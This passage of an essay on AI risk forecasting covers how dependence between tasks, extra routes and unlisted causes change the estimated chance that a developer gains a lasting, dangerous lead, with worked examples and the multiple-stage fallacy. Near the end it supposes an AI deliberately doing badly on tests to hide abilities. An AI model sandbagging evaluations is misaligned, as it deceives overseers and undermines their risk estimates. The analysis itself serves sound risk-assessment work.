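Suppose instead that a developer able to do a harder task can always do the easier ones. Anyone who can survive sabotage can then also prevent theft and speed up research, so the chance of completing all three tasks equals the chance of completing the hardest, which is 40%. This is more than three times the earlier result, even though the chance of completing each task is the same.

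The dispute about a general factor affects the risk estimate. The answer is nearer 40% if one underlying ability determines performance on all three tasks, and nearer 12% if the abilities are separate. Murray and colleagues assume that the tasks within each benchmark have a fixed order of difficulty, but admit that AI models don't always pass them in that order.

The truth could lie between the two figures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leader's AI is strong across the board. With a strong AI, its chances on the three tasks are 90%, 80% and 70%. With a weak one, they are 30%, 20% and 10%. The averages are still 60%, 50% and 40%, but now

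chance of all three = 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.255

This is a very small Bayesian network, a model of which uncertain things depend on which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks for AI risk because evidence about one part can be used to update the estimates for the rest. If the leader succeeds in speeding up its research, the probability that its AI is strong rises from 50% to 75%, and its chance of completing the other two tasks rises from 29% to 42.5%.

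The total could also be lower than 12%. A developer rushing its research may neglect security, so success on the first task makes failure on the second more likely. A strong general factor would also help the rivals' AI, including any AI they use to attempt theft.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying many cautious guesses can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican nominee for US president. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

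Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy* explains several errors that can combine in this way. Carlsmith had worried that two of them affected his own estimate: not fully imagining that the earlier stages have succeeded, and avoiding very high probabilities. People also overlook ways of skipping a stage. For example, Trump won enough delegates to skip the last stage, a fight at the convention. Yudkowsky, whom the article quotes, calls the whole method doomed.

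Avoiding high probabilities for individual steps can greatly lower the overall estimate. If six steps each have a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all six is 53%. Someone who cautiously puts each at 80% gets 26%.

jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method. Yudkowsky had used jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an especially bad example of the fallacy. jefftk replied that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, and that no other route to revival seemed likely enough to matter. Businesses also multiply steps routinely to estimate how many people will become customers, and do better than if they guessed the total directly.

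Those businesses can count how many people complete each step, which nobody can do for AI takeovers. So the example supports multiplying probabilities that have been measured well, but it doesn't show that guesses are reliable. It still seems better to keep the method and guard against its errors by using few steps, allowing probabilities above 90%, and estimating the probability of each step as though the earlier ones had happened. In the small network above, the rise from 29% to 42.5% is the kind of update that Silver's stages lacked.

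### Adding other routes

A lasting lead could come about without any of the three tasks. For example, a government that controlled most production of advanced chips might cut off all its rivals. Suppose this route has a 10% chance and is independent of the first. The developer, or the government backing it, gets the lead unless both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.208, or about 21%

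This formula would be wrong if both routes depended on surviving sabotage, because it would treat one shared step as two independent ones. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the shared step once.

There are presumably also routes that nobody has listed. Risk analysts can account for these with a leak term, a probability reserved for causes the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. A leak term of 5% would raise the 21% estimate to 25%.

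People tend to reserve too little probability for possibilities they haven't listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people lists of reasons why a car might fail to start, and found them quite insensitive to what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, likewise report that when causes are removed from a list, people don't move all of those causes' probability to "all other". A forecaster who lists two routes to a lasting lead and reserves 5% for all others should suspect that 5% is too low.

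Adding routes can exaggerate a risk, just as adding stages can understate it. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a total risk of about 40%, and ten routes are easy to invent. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Each route should therefore have a reason for being included, and two versions of the same route should count as one.

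A listed task could be easier than the measurements suggest if an AI has abilities that nobody tests for, which worries Pachocki, or if it deliberately did badly on tests. Murray and colleagues warn that underestimated abilities would make the estimates from every risk model too low at the same time. If there is a 20% chance that tests have missed so much that the true chances are 90%, 80% and 70%, the original 12% becomes about 20%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing loss-of-control risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

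### Reporting a range and what would change it

The table combines the illustrative figures, leaving out the adjustment for hidden abilities.

| | Independent tasks | Shared cause | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks succeed | 12% | 26% | 40% |
| Adding the chip route | 21% | 33% | 46% |
| Adding the reserve for unlisted routes | 25% | 36% | 49% |
| Harm, with a 25% conversion step | 6% | 9% | 12% |

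Varying the conversion step from 10% to 60% widens the range for the probability of the harm to between 2.5% and 29%. The conversion step alone changes the estimate sixfold, while the relationship between the tasks changes it only twofold once the other routes are included.

A direct estimate of the whole event is a useful check on one made by multiplying probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full report of a survey of 272 experts, puts the chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power above 10% over five years, even with pragmatic precautions. But the survey sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $100 billion, so its results can't confirm a figure near 10% for world domination.

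An estimate is more useful if it comes with the observations that would change it. If the tasks are independent, proof that a rival had stolen the leader's newest model and could keep doing so would reduce the risk from the first route to zero and the overall risk from 6% to about 4%. A security audit that raised the estimated chance of preventing theft from 50% to 90% would increase the overall risk to about 8%, because better security can protect a dangerous lead. Better security also keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but this example doesn't include the harm they could cause.

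Evidence of this sort can bring forecasters closer together. Parry and colleagues' participants gave a noticeably narrower range of estimates for outbreak risk after they saw the trial result and one another's forecasts. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials of AI-assisted hacking, which would let others check individual steps without waiting for a disaster. In the lasting-lead example, forecasters could likewise publish predictions of security test results and of the lag between developers. The conversion step is much harder to test, and neither a shorter lag nor a better audit would narrow its range of 10% to 60%.
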